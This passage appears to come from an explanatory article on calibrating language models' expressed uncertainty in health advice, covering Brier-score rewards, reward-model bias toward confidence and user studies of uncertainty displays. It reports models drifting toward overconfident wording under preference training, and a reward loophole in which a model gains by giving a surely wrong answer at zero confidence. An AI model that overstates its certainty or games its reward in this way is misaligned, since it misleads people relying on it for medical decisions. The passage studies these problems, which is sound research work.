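In another part of the study, the researchers kept the questions and answer options the same but added warnings that the case might be incomplete. The warnings barely changed the models' confidence. Tahermazandarani and colleagues regard this as a failure, but the models' accuracy also stayed about the same, so lower confidence would have made GPT-5's calibration worse.

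### The risk and the evidence behind it

Two kinds of doubt can apply to the same medical statement. A doctor may be very sure that a side effect affects one patient in ten, because large trials have measured it, or may have only a rough guess of one in ten from a few case reports. The estimated risk is the same, but the second estimate could easily change.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models could put into words both how likely an event was and how certain that prediction was. Each model received 100 simulated estimates of a risk, such as the chance of a flood or a severe drug reaction. It then chose one of seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for certainty. A score of 1 meant that the model's phrases followed the order of the underlying numbers perfectly and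 that it used the whole range.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whatever the data showed. Giving them the summary figures did not help, so the difficulty seems to be in choosing the words, not in doing the statistics.

These scores probably overstate the gap. When the researchers measured certainty by how widely the estimates varied, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The simulated predictions were also all fairly precise. For a risk near 50%, the typical spread ranged from about 7 percentage points in the least certain cases to under 2 in the most certain. None of the predictions warranted "completely uncertain", yet models scored lower if they left phrases unused.

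Even so, the result matters for health advice, because "somewhat uncertain" is close to a general caveat if a model uses it for both strong and weak evidence.

### A reward for honest confidence

Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets no more than a mistake. This encourages the model to guess and does nothing to encourage it to report its confidence accurately.

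Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this by having the model state its confidence as a number, q, between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is:

R = c − (q − c)²

The first term rewards a right answer. The second subtracts a penalty, the Brier score, which grows as the stated confidence moves away from the actual outcome. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question.

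| Stated confidence (q) | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |

The averages weight right answers by 0.6 and wrong ones by 0.4. Stating 0.9 scores slightly better when the answer is right, but the heavy penalty for confident mistakes outweighs the gain. Understating confidence by the same amount worsens the average score equally.

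If p is the chance that the answer is right, the average reward simplifies to:

Average R = p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q equals p, so the model scores highest by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so better answers also raise the score. A model cannot gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it, because that scores 0.

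The logarithmic score, another common penalty for poor calibration, lacks this property because it sets no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. If it replaced the Brier score here, a model that was right 60% of the time and stated 60% confidence would earn an average of about −0.07. It would score higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also shows mathematically that some confidence rewards favour overconfidence, so a developer can't assume that every reward involving confidence will produce accurate confidence figures.

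Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked facts it needed to answer. The table compares their method with ordinary training that rewarded only right answers.

| | Ordinary training | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|
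| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 37 points | 3 points |
| Accuracy, six other sets of questions | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other sets | 46 points | 21 points |

The model's stated confidence therefore came to match its accuracy almost perfectly on familiar questions, with hardly any loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the error was less than half that of ordinary training, but a 21-point gap could still mislead someone making a medical decision. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same kind of reward by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

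The method trains a numerical confidence score, but most chatbot answers express doubt in words. It also needs questions with known answers. A developer can check whether a model named the right drug, but there may be no agreed answer to whether a patient should wait another day before seeing a doctor.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) presents Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model to use hedges that match its internal uncertainty. The training doesn't require knowing which answers are right. In tests on several models, it substantially narrowed the gap between hedges and internal uncertainty without reducing accuracy. But the method can convey only uncertainty already present in the model, so a mistake the model makes consistently would still sound certain. Using it for long answers would also require splitting them into separate claims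 and choosing a suitable hedge for each.

The two approaches could complement each other. A calibration reward can correct a model's estimate of its reliability where answers can be checked, and training on wording can then make its language match that estimate. Neither set of results shows how well this would work for health advice.

### Why preference training can push the other way

Developers also train most chatbots on people's preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The chatbot then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people mark down hedged replies, the chatbot learns to avoid hedging.

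*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that, in data used for preference training, people were biased against phrases that weakened a claim but did not favour phrases that strengthened one, such as "I'm certain". Models with preference training used more strengthening phrases than weakening ones, while models without it did the opposite. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to replies that stated high confidence.

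The bias persists in more recent reward models. *One Bias After Another* (March 2026) found that adding expressions of uncertainty to correct answers reduced reward models' accuracy in picking the right answer by an average of 22.6%. The paper also describes a correction that reduced the bias in every model tested. The corrected models still preferred a direct answer when they could tell which answer was right, so the correction did not simply make them favour hedging everywhere.

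Even a mild preference for confidence could undo a calibration reward. In the earlier example, a model that was right 60% of the time scored 0.09 higher on average by stating 0.6 than by stating 0.9. If a developer added a second score that gave the more confident version a bonus of 0.1, the model would score higher on average by stating 0.9.

People don't dislike all hedges. In *MetaFaith*, human judges preferred replies written with the longer prompts to those written with a short instruction 83% of the time. Both versions could contain hedges, so the judges seem to have valued hedges that matched the model's confidence. Developers may therefore want to ask raters whether a reply was suitably confident, as well as which one they liked.

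### What readers do with marked doubt

An accurate hedge is useful only if it changes what readers do. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a model's wrong answers when they began with "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal phrase "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Two hedges with nearly the same meaning can therefore affect readers differently, and a calibration score for the model would not show that difference.

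Villavicencio and colleagues tested where to mark the doubt. They randomly divided 192 American adults with no medical job into four groups. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions after reading an AI answer, which was right for four questions and wrong for the other four. They could follow links in the answer or search the web. The text of the answers was the same for everyone, but the display varied:

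- no information about uncertainty
- a bar and percentage for the whole answer
- a diagram of the reasoning, with a percentage for each step
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less sure

| Where the doubt was marked | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
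| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading individual words to mark doubt made people significantly more likely to agree with the AI. They may have taken the unshaded words as approved, though the experiment did not test that explanation. Readers of news headlines responded similarly to unmarked stories when only some false stories carried a warning. Marking doubt on the whole answer or on the reasoning steps made people less sure of their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI.

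The diagram of reasoning steps also reduced outside checking. People who saw it clicked a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking the answers themselves. One participant who saw it did not verify the answers because "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information".

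The remaining searches were better directed. People who saw the diagram searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right, while the group without any display showed no significant difference. The diagram did not lead to more right answers in this trial, and people in every group still agreed with the AI roughly half the time when it was wrong. A display that helps people save their effort for doubtful answers could still be valuable.

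The lack of improvement may be partly due to the questions, which were hard enough that some people searched carefully and still got them wrong. The researchers also used the model's uncertainty estimates without correcting them. Such estimates are often overconfident, so better ones might have helped. The three displays differed both in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty and in where they showed it, so we can't tell whether placement alone caused the differences. The trial also tested numbers and graphics, which people may treat differently from hedging words.

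Telling readers what to do about a doubtful claim may work better than only marking it as doubtful. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the doubtful parts of a long answer, explains why each may be unreliable and suggests how to respond. In a study with 18 participants, people checked answers more efficiently with this tool than with confidence markings alone, and found the work less demanding. The sample was very small, but the result fits the case for specific caveats.

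### Doubt taken for tact

Readers may also disagree about why a speaker is hedging. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert (2006) studied how people interpret a doctor's statement that they will "possibly" develop a condition. People can take the word as a statement about probability or as a polite way to soften bad news. They were more likely to take it as politeness when the condition was serious, and those who did thought the condition more probable.

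This makes a calibrated "possibly" harder to use where the stakes are highest. A doctor who says "possibly" to mean a one-in-ten chance of a serious illness may leave the patient thinking it is much more likely, while the same word about a minor complaint would be taken more literally. The error could send someone to hospital unnecessarily or make them take a real danger more seriously.

It isn't clear whether people attribute the same tact to a chatbot. Some may assume a machine has no reason to spare their feelings, while others may take its friendly tone as a sign that it does. A model could avoid this ambiguity by giving a number and the reason for its doubt, such as "about one in ten people with these symptoms have it, and a blood test can tell". This only works if the model has good evidence for the number.

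### True statements with a missing warning

Even if a model's hedges were perfectly calibrated and every reader understood them, they would show only how likely its claims are to be true. In the toothache example, the limits of two tablets at a time and eight in 24 hours are correct for most adults, so a well-calibrated model should state them confidently. If its confidence were 1, the calibration reward would be 1 − (1 − 1)² = 1, the highest possible. The missing warning about cold remedies would not lower the reward, because the formula scores only the answer the model gave.

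Adding doubt to those limits, as in "The maximum is probably eight tablets", would weaken a sound instruction and still leave the reader unaware of the paracetamol in the cold remedy.

A developer could instead apply the reward to completeness. Doctors would list what each answer needs, as they do for benchmarks that score omissions, and c would be 1 only if the answer contained everything essential. The model would then learn to state the chance that its answer included everything essential. If it omitted a vital warning from one answer in five, an accurate figure would be 80%.

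That figure would be a better reason for caution than "everyone is different", and it might persuade some readers to ring a pharmacist. But someone with a cold remedy in the cupboard would still not know to check its label.
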